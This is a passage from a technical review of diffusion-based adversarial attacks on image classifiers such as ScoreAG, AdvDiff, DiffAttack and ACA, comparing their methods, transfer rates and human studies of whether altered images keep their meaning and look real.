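For ImageNet, the attack runs on latents, so the squared error compares two compressed grids rather than pixels. Because each cell of the grid stands for a whole patch, changing a few cells can redraw a small object while adding little to the squared error. Kollovieh and colleagues remark that the model has more freedom in how it reconstructs the photograph. For a benchmark on ImageNet photographs, they used different scales than for CIFAR, setting s_x to 0.5 and starting s_y at 8. An attack took 79 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 15 seconds for sampling without guidance.

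In the best-known result, ScoreAG removed a small fish from a picture of a tiger shark, and the classifier then called the shark a hammerhead. The ℓ∞ distance of 188/255 means that at least one pixel value changed by almost three quarters of the full range, as expected where water replaced the fish. The ℓ2 distance of 18.47 is harder to interpret, because changing every value in a 36×36-pixel square by 0.3 gives about 18.7, while a faint difference of 11/255 across the whole picture gives about 19. The encoder and decoder alone can cause such faint differences, so the missing fish may account for only part of the ℓ2 distance.

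It isn't certain that the missing fish fooled the classifier, because the attack could also alter the rest of the picture, and ordinary classifiers react to patterns that people can't see. Kollovieh and colleagues conclude that details like the fish are important classification cues, which is plausible, since classifiers often rely on context. Someone could test whether the fish mattered by pasting it back into the altered picture, or by erasing it from the original with an image editor, and running the classifier again.

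The other selected examples include a golden retriever classified as a cocker spaniel, a spider monkey as a gibbon, a pickup truck as a convertible, and broccoli as a custard apple. Several of these pairs are similar, and a subtle change to a dog's ears or coat could be a real step towards the other breed without most people being able to tell. The team chose CIFAR-10 for its human study partly because high-resolution datasets often have classes that only experts can distinguish, so the largest changes ScoreAG makes have been tested the least.

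### Does removing an object preserve the semantics?

The shark picture keeps its true class and shows no sign of editing, but its content has changed because one of the two animals is gone. Under ScoreAG's definition, whether the edit preserves semantics depends on whether the output of the oracle Ω includes the fish.

Kollovieh and colleagues speak of preserving the "core semantics" and treat the fish as a minor detail. That is reasonable for a dataset that gives each photograph one label, but it would be less reasonable if the same photograph came from a survey of small reef fish.

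The attack does not distinguish important details from minor ones. The class-conditional model favours pictures that look like tiger sharks and does not preserve details that such pictures don't need. Only the squared error protects those details, and its penalty depends only on the size of the numerical change. In a picture of the class "street", removing a distant pedestrian therefore incurs no greater penalty than removing a bollard of the same size and contrast. An attacker who needs a particular person or event to remain recognisable would have to add a term that protects it.

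For testing a classifier, however, the missing fish is an advantage. The altered picture could be an ordinary photograph of a tiger shark, so a classifier that labels it a hammerhead might make the same mistake on real underwater photographs.

### The claim of complete coverage

Kollovieh and colleagues argue that transformation gives a more comprehensive assessment than norm limits do, because it includes semantics-preserving adversarial examples outside the norm balls as well as all of those inside "as captured by the generative model". The shark and the CIFAR images made at low values of s_x support the claim about examples outside the balls, but the claim that transformation includes all of those inside is much more doubtful.

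Taken literally, the claim means that the distribution the attack tries to sample from gives every such image some probability. This is a weak property, because a model that turns Gaussian noise into images usually gives at least a tiny probability to almost anything, including television static and photographs of the wrong class. If "captured" means that the model gives an image a reasonably high probability, then many of the adversarial examples that PGD finds are not captured, since real photographs rarely contain their faint speckle. The team's explanation of purification depends on this, because ScoreAG is supposed to remove adversarial changes by moving an image back to the region of clean pictures, so the adversarial image must start outside that region.

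Sampling can miss adversarial examples even among images to which the model assigns high probability. If one kind of adversarial example makes up 1% of the distribution for a given photograph, twenty independent samples miss it 82% of the time, and a hundred miss it 37% of the time. The benchmark procedure stops at the first success, so it normally yields one adversarial example per photograph and no information about the others.

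The samples are probably less varied than independent draws from that distribution. Large guidance scales concentrate the distribution around a few images, as in the one-dimensional example, and the one-step prediction may narrow it further. When Xu and colleagues ran DPS 50 times on the same input, pixel values had an average standard deviation of only 0.045. (They give 0.394 for the model trained for the task, but the same four digits appear in their table of average scores, so one entry may be a copying error.) Burns and Fridovich-Keil found that this kind of approximation can also give the wrong relative weight to separate groups of plausible images. Neither team tested ScoreAG, but a similar test would be easy to run by attacking one photograph a hundred times and counting the different changes that result.

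A failed attack therefore doesn't show that a photograph is immune to attack. In the comparison of scales, which used fixed settings, the attack failed on between 0.10% and 0.34% of CIFAR-10 images. In the benchmark, which raised s_y after each failure, robust accuracy fell to 0.00%, so those images were vulnerable too. On ImageNet photographs, Kollovieh and colleagues report that ScoreAG left one adversarially trained classifier with 2.5% robust accuracy, while the LPA attack, which limits the LPIPS distance, left it with 1.6%. LPA must have fooled the classifier on some photographs where ScoreAG failed. Those photographs count against the claim only if LPA's images still showed the right class, which nobody checked.

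## Other diffusion-based attack designs

Several other attacks combine a diffusion model with a classifier, but differ from ScoreAG in where the classifier's gradient enters, what ties the result to a source photograph, how much of the denoising process they run, and what access to the classifier they need. ScoreAG runs the classifier on the one-step prediction at every step, pulls that prediction towards the photograph, starts from pure noise, and needs white-box access.

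| Attack | Where the classifier acts | Tie to a photograph | Denoising used | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | on the noisy image at each step, and on the starting noise | none | all of it, several times over | white-box |
| ScoreAdv | as in AdvDiff | optional blending of the photograph's main regions | all of it, several times over | white-box |
| AdvPP, ImageNet version | on the one-step prediction at each step | a diffusion model fine-tuned on the photograph | all, or only the last part | white-box |
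| DiffAttack | on the finished image, with the gradient carried back through the steps | attention maps | last 5 of 20 steps | a substitute network |
| ACA | on the finished image, with the gradient applied directly to the noise | squared error and a limit on changes to the noise | all | a substitute network |
| IDATA | as in DiffAttack | changes to coarse structure only | adjustable | a substitute network |
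| 2026 query attack | through the confidences it returns | a limit on each change | the last steps | queries |

### Guidance on the noisy image

*AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) generates misclassified images from a class label alone, as ScoreAG's synthesis does. The attack runs as follows, where y is the intended class and ỹ is the wrong label.

1. Draw random noise to start from.
2. Let a class-conditional diffusion model take one ordinary denoising step towards class y, which gives a slightly less noisy image x.
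3. Run the classifier on x, and replace x with x + σ² · s · ∇ₓ log p(ỹ | x), where σ² is the variance of the fresh noise in this step and s is the guidance scale.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image is finished. Keep it if the classifier labels it ỹ.
5. Compute the classifier's gradient on the finished image, add a multiple of it to the starting noise, and run the whole process again.

Step 3 comes from Bayes' rule, like ScoreAG's guidance, but it gives the classifier the noisy image instead of the one-step prediction. This takes less compute because the gradient doesn't have to pass back through the diffusion network. However, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier can't recognise anything in a very noisy image, so the guidance does little in the early steps. They suggest training a separate classifier on noisy images.

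The justification for step 5 is weak because the derivation uses an approximation that is accurate only when the starting noise is close to the finished image, and the two are almost independent. In practice, step 5 matters less than step 3. Dai and colleagues found that step 3 alone fools the classifier most of the time, and that repeating the whole process many times lowers image quality. They settled on five repetitions for ImageNet and ten for MNIST.

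An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 99.8% of the ImageNet images that AdvDiff generated. The images stayed fairly realistic as a set, with an FID of 16.2, compared with 12.3 for the diffusion model's normal output. However, the table of success rates doesn't include normal output, so it doesn't show how many of the errors would have happened without guidance.

Dai and colleagues used human participants to check labels only on MNIST. Twenty participants flagged 10.2% of AdvDiff's images as having turned into a different digit, compared with 42.5% of those from the 2018 GAN attack. On ImageNet, Dai and colleagues relied on statistics of image features to detect changes of class.

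*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) uses the same two kinds of guidance and adds an optional reference photograph. A tool called ScoreCAM first makes a heat map of the regions in the photograph that most support the classifier's answer. It multiplies the photograph by each of several masks taken from the classifier's internal features, and gives more weight to masks that keep the output for the true class high. At each denoising step, ScoreAdv then blends a noisy copy of the photograph into the generated image, most strongly where the heat map is bright.

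The heat map protects the parts of the image that the classifier relies on, which may not be the parts people rely on. If the classifier recognises a shark partly by the water around it, the heat map will preserve some of the water and allow the attack to change parts of the shark.

ScoreAdv can also attack face recognition models, and for these Huang and Tang use the one-step prediction instead of the noisy image. They explain that the recognition model was trained on clean pictures, so a noisy image would give a poor measure of similarity. The same reasoning applies to ordinary ImageNet classifiers, but ScoreAdv uses the noisy image for those.

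On 1,000 ImageNet images, ScoreAdv fooled a ResNet-50 97.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for AdvDiff in the same test. Huang and Tang judge image quality with FID, LPIPS and two measures of pixel similarity, none of which can show that the true class is unchanged.

AdvDiffuser, a 2023 attack by another group, adds PGD steps to the sampling process instead of a guidance term derived from Bayes' rule. In their own implementation of it, Dai and colleagues measured a success rate of 95.4% on ResNet-50, with an FID of 26.8. They attribute the lower image quality to the PGD steps disturbing the normal generation process. The comparison needs some caution because they implemented a competitor to their own method themselves.

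NatADiff, by Collins and colleagues, also generates images from noise, but it aims for the region where two classes meet. According to *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), NatADiff's text prompt names both the true class and a chosen wrong class. It combines this with classifier guidance and "time-travel" sampling, which returns to a noisier level and repeats some of the steps. Song, Go and Jung describe the purpose as better transfer to other classifiers. The danger is that a picture may really show features of both classes. If a shark has the head of a hammerhead and the stripes of a tiger shark, neither label is clearly wrong.

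### A victim distribution times a distance distribution

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik call their attack AdvPP. They treat an adversarial example as a random draw from a product of two distributions,

p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x)

The victim distribution p_vic is high where the classifier gives the wrong label. It is proportional to exp(−c · f(x, ỹ)), where f is a loss such as the cross-entropy towards the target label ỹ, and c sets the strength of the attack. The distance distribution p_dis is high for images that resemble the original. If p_dis is the Gaussian that corresponds to squared ℓ2 distance, sampling from the product of p_vic and p_dis amounts to a noisy version of the optimisation that Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2013.

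A simple example shows why a learned distance distribution could do better. Suppose that two numbers describe a picture, one for brightness and one for the shape of a pen stroke, and that the log-probability of the wrong label rises by 1 for each unit of change in either. Multiplying a Gaussian by the classifier's term moves its centre along each dimension by c times the variance in that dimension. With c = 1 and the plain ℓ2 Gaussian of variance 1, brightness and shape both move by one unit. If the learned distribution has a variance of 1 for brightness and 0.01 for shape, because brightness varies freely but shape hardly does, brightness still moves by one unit but shape moves by only 0.01.

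ScoreAG's transformation attack fits the same scheme with three factors: the class-conditional density, a Gaussian around the photograph, and the classifier's probability of the wrong label. AdvPP uses one learned distribution in place of the first two.

For MNIST, Zhang and colleagues train a small model on rotated, shifted and distorted copies of a single digit. They draw many samples from the product and discard those that fail to fool the classifier. From the rest, they keep the ones that a different classifier most confidently assigns to the original digit, then select the most probable of these under the model.

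For ImageNet, one attack fine-tunes a pretrained diffusion model on a single photograph so that its samples resemble that photograph. During sampling, it adds the classifier's gradient, computed on the one-step prediction, and divides the total strength equally among the steps. The attack is slow because every photograph needs its own fine-tuned model.

The MNIST experiment is unusually fair in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues adjusted every attack until about 90% of its images still showed the original digit, as judged by five people. They generated the images against an adversarially trained network and then compared how often the images fooled several classifiers.

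| Classifier | AdvPP | The same approach with an ℓ2 Gaussian | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked network | 100% | 30.2% | 25.3% |
| Same design, no adversarial training | 61.4% | 17.4% | 15.1% |
| ResNet with adversarial training | 18.5% | 8.8% | 7.2% |
| Classifier with a robustness certificate | 39.2% | 12.3% | 10.7% |

The 100% is guaranteed, because AdvPP discards every image that doesn't fool the attacked network. This selection may also explain the other rows. Only 30.2% of the Gaussian attack's images fooled the attacked network. If these included every image that fooled the certified classifier, 41% of them (12.3/30.2) fooled both, slightly more than AdvPP's 39.2%. The same calculation gives 58% for the network without adversarial training, close to AdvPP's 61.4%. These are upper limits, and people might have rejected more images from the selected group. Still, we can't tell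 from the table how much of AdvPP's advantage comes from the learned distance distribution. Applying the same selection to the Gaussian attack would make that comparison possible.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 misclassified between 84.5% and 91.3% of AdvPP's images, depending on c. People saw each altered image beside its original and had to pick out the altered one. This tests whether people can see the edits, but it doesn't check whether the altered image still fits its original label.

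### Changing the latent of a photograph

In *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduce DiffAttack, which converts a photograph into a partly noisy latent and adjusts that latent until the denoised picture fools a classifier, instead of adding guidance while an image forms. It uses Stable Diffusion, a widely available latent diffusion model that takes text prompts.

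To get the latent, they run the deterministic sampler backwards, a procedure known as DDIM inversion. They then make 30 updates to the latent, each of which denoises it, runs the classifier on the result, and carries the gradient back through every denoising step. The updates reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

- The attack loss falls as the classifier becomes less confident in the true label.
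- The transfer loss uses cross-attention maps, which record how strongly the diffusion model links each part of the picture to a word in the prompt. The prompt is the name of the true class, and the loss is the variance of its map. Lowering it spreads the attention evenly, so the model no longer links the word to the object in particular.
- The structure loss uses self-attention maps, which record how each part of the picture relates to the other parts. It is the squared difference between the maps for the altered latent and for the original one.

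The structure loss mostly protects layout. Jianqi Chen and colleagues chose self-attention because it captures structure while largely ignoring appearance, so the loss may allow texture or colour to change. Such changes are harmless for many objects, but they could matter when two breeds of dog have the same build. The transfer loss can work against this protection. It rewards images in which a model trained on a huge number of captioned images no longer detects the named object, perhaps sometimes because people can't see it either. However, removing the transfer loss had little effect in a test with images made against an Inception-v3 network, where the average accuracy of other classifiers was 66.5% without the loss and 65.4% with it.

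The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Images made against a ResNet-50 reduced that network's accuracy from 92.7% to 3.7%, and reduced the average accuracy of ten other networks from about 89% to 39.2%. The best norm-bounded attack in the comparison was only slightly less effective on the other ten, reducing their average to 40.9%. Jianqi Chen and colleagues use FID as their indicator of how noticeable the changes are to people. DiffAttack's FID was 62.6, much lower than the norm-bounded attack's 79.8, and the unmodified photographs scored 57.8. DiffAttack transferred best for images made against four of the six networks tested, while a norm-bounded attack did better for those made against Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt.

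Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, describe a related method, Adversarial Content Attack or ACA. It searches for a misclassified image along the diffusion model's data manifold. In practice the search works as follows:

1. A captioning model writes a prompt for the photograph, such as "a lego fire truck with an american flag on it".
2. DDIM inversion converts the photograph all the way to noise.
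3. Inversion errors build up, so the program adjusts the diffusion model's empty-prompt input at each step until denoising reproduces the photograph.
4. The program changes the noise, denoises it, and computes a loss on the finished picture. The loss rewards misclassification and has a small penalty on the squared difference from the photograph.
5. It updates the noise, keeps every number within a fixed distance κ of its starting value, and returns to step 4.

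Carrying the gradient back through the full denoising process would use too much memory, so ACA replaces that step with multiplication by a constant, about 14.58, which comes from the formula for adding noise to an image. The constant's value doesn't matter, because the update rescales the gradient to a fixed length and later keeps only its sign. In effect, ACA takes the direction in which the finished image should change and applies it directly to the noise, much as AdvDiff does in its last step, ignoring how denoising turns a change in the noise into a change in the image. The approximation can still work because ACA recomputes the gradient after each change, but it doesn't guarantee that the path follows the manifold in an adversarial direction.

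The limit κ also makes ACA norm-bounded, but in noise space rather than pixel space. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues assume that a small enough change to the noise keeps the picture consistent with the original. Norm-bounded pixel attacks rely on the same assumption about changes to pixels.

They tested ACA against ten networks on the same kind of ImageNet set as DiffAttack, and report that it beat earlier unrestricted attacks by an average of 13.3% to 50.4% when the images had to transfer to other networks. Those eight earlier attacks alter shape, texture or colour, and none uses a diffusion model. DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA are the three diffusion-based attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested with human raters.

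### How much denoising to run

An attack can change more of a photograph, even its layout, if it first converts the photograph to nearly pure noise. Adding only a little noise leaves most of the picture fixed. Jianqi Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off before they added the structure loss, and the FID was 97.9 when they inverted 10 of the 20 steps and 66.7 when they inverted 5. AdvPP offers a similar control, because its sampler can start from a moderately noisy copy of the photograph instead of pure noise.

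Diff-PGD, another attack from 2023, adds partial denoising to the PGD loop. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization and Transferability Enhancement* (2025) describes it as using SDEdit during the gradient optimisation. SDEdit adds some noise to a picture and then denoises it, which removes many unnatural patterns. With this step inside the loop, PGD searches for changes that still fool the classifier after denoising.

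*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes the latent that Stable Diffusion's encoder produces and passes it straight to the decoder, without any denoising. The decoder alone tends to produce smooth, large-scale changes rather than fine speckle, and a soft penalty keeps the picture close to the original. Part of the natural look of latent attacks may therefore come from the decoder, so comparisons should separate its effect from that of the diffusion process.

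Memory has also limited how early in the denoising process these attacks intervene. Backpropagating through the denoising steps normally requires storing the intermediate results of every step. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *IDATA* that earlier attacks often intervene within the last tenth of the process, partly for this reason and partly because gradients become unstable over long chains.

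IDATA removes the memory limit by making every step exactly reversible. It keeps two copies of the latent, x and y, and updates them in turn. In simplified form,

x′ = x + g(y), then y′ = y + h(x′)

where g and h stand for calculations with the diffusion network. Given x′ and y′, the program can compute h(x′) and subtract it to recover y, and then compute g(y) and subtract it to recover x. It can therefore rebuild each intermediate result when it needs it, and memory use stays constant however many steps there are. The price is extra computation, because the program has to repeat the network's calculations on the way back.

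IDATA also splits the latent into coarse and fine components and changes only the coarse ones. Pan and colleagues argue that different classifiers all rely on coarse structure, so such changes should transfer better and leave fewer visible artefacts. They report that IDATA beat earlier attacks in success rate, memory use and visual quality across several datasets and types of network. But coarse structure includes the object's shape, which people also use to recognise it, so an attack that reaches deep into the process and changes only coarse structure has more ways to alter the true class. LPIPS, one of the measures Pan and colleagues use, doesn't measure whether the true class has changed.

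### Transfer attacks

A black-box attack is called a transfer attack if it relies on a substitute network, and a query attack if it uses the victim network's outputs. DiffAttack, ACA and IDATA are designed for transfer. AdvDiff, AdvPP and ScoreAdv use the gradient of whichever network they are given, so they can be either white-box or transfer attacks.

AdvDiff's images fooled the ResNet-50 they were made for 99.8% of the time, but a ResNet-152 only 20.5% of the time and an Inception-v3 14.9%. Dai and colleagues also tried an untargeted version, which pushes the image away from the true label instead of towards a chosen wrong one. It fooled those two networks 52.0% and 42.7% of the time, but image quality worsened, with the FID rising from 16.2 to 22.8. The untargeted version probably transfers better because the features that support the true class are more similar across networks than those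 that support a particular wrong class.

Published transfer rates are too inconsistent for small differences to mean much. For images made against ResNet-50 and tested on Inception-v3, Jianqi Chen and colleagues report that DiffAttack reduced accuracy to 31.0%, an error rate of 69%. For the same attack and pair of networks, Dai and colleagues measured a success rate of 43.9%, and Huang and Tang measured 42.1%. The gap is partly because the 69% includes photographs that Inception-v3 gets wrong even when they are unmodified, which are 19.5% of the total. Dai and colleagues also ran DiffAttack on generated pictures instead of photographs. Figures can conflict even within one paper. Dai and colleagues give DiffAttack's success rate against the network BEiT as 78.0% in the main text and 38.6% in the supplement.

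Images that ScoreAdv made to fool a VGG-19 network also fooled nine other networks 50.9% of the time on average, compared with 43.7% for AdvDiff. Much of this lead comes from two MLP-Mixers, an unusual type of network, which ScoreAdv fooled 85.7% and 75.0% of the time. On the remaining seven networks, the averages are 42.5% for ScoreAdv and 39.8% for AdvDiff.

### Query attacks and the two meanings of "score-based"

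In 2026, Yuhang Chen, Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues published the first attack that builds confidence queries into the reverse diffusion process. Like DiffAttack, it starts by inverting a photograph partway to noise. At each noise level, it decodes the current latent into a picture, sends slightly altered versions to the victim model, and uses the returned confidences to decide how to change the latent. Then it takes an ordinary denoising step.

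They tried six existing ways to choose the change. One, NES, picks a random direction u and compares the log-probability of a wrong label after a small step along u with its log-probability after an equal step the other way. If the step length is 0.01 and the log-probabilities are −4.58 and −4.62, the difference of 0.04 over a total distance of 0.02 gives a slope of 2 in that direction. Averaging u times its slope over many random directions estimates the gradient without access to the network's parameters.

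With 720 queries per image, the attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers to 12.1%, with an FID of 59.6. The strongest transfer attack in the comparison reduced it to 17.7%, with an FID of 72.0. Unlike a transfer attack, which does not contact the victim model until the final attempt, the query attack needs a model that returns confidence scores and accepts hundreds of near-identical images.

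Yuhang Chen and colleagues also tested two ways to get more from a small number of queries. Adaptive-target guidance finds the wrong class to which the victim model currently assigns the highest probability and uses the diffusion model to move the picture towards that class. With one extra query per step, it lowered average accuracy by 4.1 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on which of the six methods it was combined with. The researchers warn that it can add visible features of the other class. Target-search guidance instead uses further queries to find a small change to make to the numerical form of the original prompt. With 60 queries per step for the latent, this lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points and raised the FID by at most 0.7.

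In the title's phrase "score-based black-box attack", the "score" is the confidence that a classifier returns for each class. Score-based attacks use these confidences, whereas decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. The "score" in ScoreCAM also refers to the classifier's output. In research on generative models, the score is instead the gradient of the log-density of images. An attack can use confidences without any generative model, and ScoreAG uses a score-based generative model with white-box access. Yuhang Chen and colleagues' attack involves both kinds of score, because it uses the victim's confidences to steer a diffusion model.

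Song, Go and Jung also use the term for confidences. Their attack, which makes the language-model edits to backgrounds, weather and surfaces described earlier, searches for a written instruction instead of a change to a latent. In each round, the language model proposes one edit of each kind. The program compares the victim's confidence in the true class with its highest confidence in any other class, and reports the most effective edit to the language model. It also combines edits and keeps a combination only if it brings the victim closer to an error. When the victim makes a mistake, the language model checks whether the main object is still the same and the edit looks plausible. It does this in place of people and can make errors of its own. To prevent one form of cheating, Song, Go and Jung count an attack as a failure if the instruction names another ImageNet class and the victim predicts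 that class.

### Results on adversarially trained classifiers

Several of these papers tested their images on an Inception-v3 network adversarially trained with one-step attacks. This training gives much weaker protection than training with PGD.

| Attack | Ordinary network used to make the images | Misclassified by the adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | Inception-v3 | 54.0% |
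| ScoreAdv | Inception-v3 | 57.6% |
| AdvPP, strongest setting | ResNet-50 | 51.4% |
| AdvDiff, targeted | ResNet-50 | 19.4% |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | ResNet-50 | 60.1% |

Each row comes from the paper that introduced the attack, so the images and counting rules may differ. The numbers may also include mistakes the network would make without an attack. In the DiffAttack experiments, this network had a 19.2% error rate even under an attack that barely transfers, so up to about a third of DiffAttack's 54.0% may have nothing to do with the attack.

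Attacks can reach such rates without a diffusion model. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Natural Color Fool, which changes only colours, fooled the adversarially trained Inception-v3 61.1% of the time. It also beat AdvPP on two other adversarially trained networks, although people could spot its changes much more easily.

Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues report that ACA outperforms earlier unrestricted attacks by an average of 16.8% to 48.0% across a set of defence methods. In tests on four adversarially trained networks, the strongest query attacks from Yuhang Chen and colleagues beat the transfer attacks on both accuracy and FID.

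Dai and colleagues also tried a harder target, a ResNet-50 trained on PGD attacks. It misclassified 92.4% of AdvDiff's images, 90.6% of AdvDiffuser's and 88.4% of DiffAttack's, compared with 56.2% for AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255. It misclassified 81.5% of the images from the 2018 GAN attack, run with a stronger generator. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so this network probably misclassifies many ordinary images too. The lack of a result for unguided images therefore matters most for this network.

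Dai and colleagues also trained a small MNIST network on AdvDiff images, 1,000 for each digit. Its accuracy under a new AdvDiff attack was 32.0%, compared with 7.9% for an ordinary network and 13.5% for one trained on PGD attacks. Under a PGD attack, its accuracy was 16.8%, compared with 79.2% for the PGD-trained network. They attribute the limited gain against AdvDiff to the unlimited variety of starting noise, which lets the attack keep producing images unlike those in the training set.

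## Testing whether the meaning is preserved

The success rate of an attack is the share of its images that the classifier assigns to a class other than the intended one. For an unrestricted attack, this number means little until someone checks what the images show. If an attacker replaced every horse photograph in a test set with a photograph of a dog, a perfect classifier would label them all "dog", and the attack would have a success rate of 100% if the correct label were still recorded as "horse". Real attacks change the class of only some images, but the success rate doesn't measure how many. An attack with a lower success rate can therefore be the better one. An attack that fools the classifier on every image but preserves the class of only 70% produces 70 adversarial examples per hundred attempts, while one that fools it on 80% and preserves the class of 95% of those produces 76.

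A second classifier can't replace a human check. The GAN attack by Song and colleagues uses an auxiliary classifier to keep the picture in its intended class. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that this attack still needs human evaluation, because the classifier's agreement doesn't ensure that the image looks realistic to people.

Researchers rarely test whether these attacks preserve an image's meaning. In *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) surveyed image attacks of this kind and found too few such tests. Kollovieh and colleagues write that none of the unrestricted attacks they used for comparison came with a human study of whether meaning is preserved, and they argue that such studies should become standard.

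### ScoreAG's human study

Kollovieh and colleagues recruited 60 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to label 200 CIFAR-10 images. The images were in four groups of 50, with all ten classes equally represented in each. Participants could also answer "Other / I don't know". They saw the adversarial images before the unmodified ones, so that they couldn't recognise an altered image from having seen the original. Each image's human label was its most common answer.

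| Group of 50 images | Classifier correct | People correct | 95% interval for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified photographs | 98% | 100% | 93–100% |
| Generated without guidance | 94% | 94% | 84–98% |
| Transformed photographs (s_x = 16, s_y = 48) | 2% | 94% | 84–98% |
| Synthesised adversarial images (s_y = 0.125) | 0% | 70% | 56–81% |

The paper doesn't give the intervals in the last column. They come from Wilson's formula for a proportion p measured on n images,

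( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 and n = 50. For p = 0.94, this gives 0.909 ± 0.071.

The result for transformation is good. People misjudged three of the 50 transformed photographs and none of the 50 unmodified ones. If three errors fell at random among those 100 images, all three would land in the same group about a quarter of the time, so the result is consistent with an attack that never changes an image's apparent class. It is also consistent with one that changes the apparent class of one image in seven. The classifier was wrong on 49 of the transformed photographs and people were right on 47, so at least 46 of the 50 both fooled the classifier and kept their class.

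Synthesis did much worse, at 70%. Kollovieh and colleagues compare this with the 10% expected from random guessing, but it is more useful to compare it with the 94% for images from the same generator without guidance. A gap that large between two groups of 50 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

Some of the gap probably comes from selection, because the team discarded every image that the classifier labelled as intended. Judging by the unguided group, the generator draws something unrecognisable or wrong about 6% of the time. If that rate stays the same under guidance and the classifier rejects the intended label for all of those images, their share of the images kept depends on how often it rejects the label overall. If it does so for 20 guided images in 100, the six bad drawings make up 30% of those kept, which would explain the whole gap. If it does so for 60 in 100, they make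 up only 10%, and guidance must account for the rest of the gap. Accuracy had already fallen substantially at this scale, so guidance probably caused part of the gap.

Majority votes also hide disagreement. The paper reports only the majority label, so an image that 31 of the 60 people call a horse counts the same as one that all 60 call a horse. In Song and colleagues' study of MNIST digits, the five workers were unanimous on only about half of the adversarial images.

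The order of viewing may have made the adversarial images look slightly worse than they are. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and blurred, and people may get better at reading them with practice. They had the least practice when they labelled the adversarial images.

### Images the study doesn't cover

The 50 transformed photographs had an average ℓ2 distance of 0.68 from their originals, but the paper's table of settings lists a median of 1.12 for the same scales. Until the difference is explained, it is safest to read the 94% as a result for changes of about 0.68.

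ScoreAG's benchmark results come from different images than the rated ones. On ordinary CIFAR classifiers, the benchmark used s_x = 48 instead of 16, which keeps the result closer to the photograph. Most of the benchmark images therefore probably kept their class at least as well as the rated ones, except perhaps where the program had to raise s_y several times.

That reasoning doesn't extend to adversarially trained classifiers. The team used a larger s_y for these classifiers, whose gradients tend to resemble the target class. Zhang and colleagues saw this resemblance on MNIST when they generated images by following only the classifier's preference for a chosen digit, with nothing to keep the images realistic. An ordinary classifier produced indistinct shapes, while an adversarially trained one produced clearly legible digits. When they added a squared ℓ2 penalty to keep the image close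 to an original digit, the results showed traces of both the original and the target. Kollovieh and colleagues report no human labels for images made against adversarially trained classifiers.

They also report none for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet or ImageNet. For ImageNet, they rely on their own inspection of selected examples, including the shark without its fish.

### Rating how real an image looks

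In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues instead tested whether altered photographs look as real as unaltered ones. They chose 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each contained one ImageNet object and no visible filter or watermark. The classifier under attack, a ResNet-50 with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, labelled all of them correctly. An ordinary ResNet-50 would have been a weaker test, because attacks can fool it with changes too faint to see.

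The test used six attacks with settings from their original papers. Three of them change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, while cAdv and Natural Color Fool recolour regions of it. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models.

The 34,600 ratings come from 346 people, each of whom judged the images of one attack. They first had to pass a colour vision test and identify the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. They then saw 50 real and 50 altered images, one at a time, and rated each on SCOOTER's scale from −2 (modified) to +2 (real). Six further images tested their attention. Three were obviously corrupted, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The study excluded anyone who failed two or more of these checks.

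### Why finding no difference isn't enough

In the usual statistical test, researchers assume that two groups are the same and look for evidence against this. If they find none, the groups may be alike, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

Suppose that real images score 0.5 higher than altered ones on average and that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2. With ten independent ratings of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 × √(2/10), about 0.54, so a gap of 0.5 would not be statistically significant. If "no significant difference" counted as success, an attack could therefore pass just because the study recruited too few people. With 1,000 ratings of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.054, and even a gap of 0.15 would be significant, whether or not a difference that small matters.

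An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the true difference is large enough to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin within which a difference doesn't matter, which is 0.2 rating points in SCOOTER. The attack passes only if one test rejects a difference above +0.2 and another rejects one below −0.2. Statisticians call this procedure "two one-sided tests". At the 5% level, it is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and +0.2.

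In the example with a gap of 0.15, 1,000 ratings of each kind give an interval from 0.06 to 0.24, so the attack fails for lack of evidence. With 10,000, the interval is 0.12 to 0.18, and the attack passes. Under this method, more data help an attack whose true gap is small enough. SCOOTER's actual calculation is more complicated because ratings by the same person, or of the same image, aren't independent. Fazlija and colleagues fit a model that accounts for suspicious raters and odd-looking photographs before they run the two tests.

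The margin is based on data from the three colour attacks. A computer drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants for each attack and calculated each group's average rating of the real photographs. In the most variable case, the averages ran from 0.75 to 1.11, or roughly 0.2 on either side of the overall mean. A gap smaller than about 0.2 could therefore come from the choice of participants.

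### SCOOTER's results

None of the six attacks passed.

| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Mean rating, altered images | Mean rating, real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

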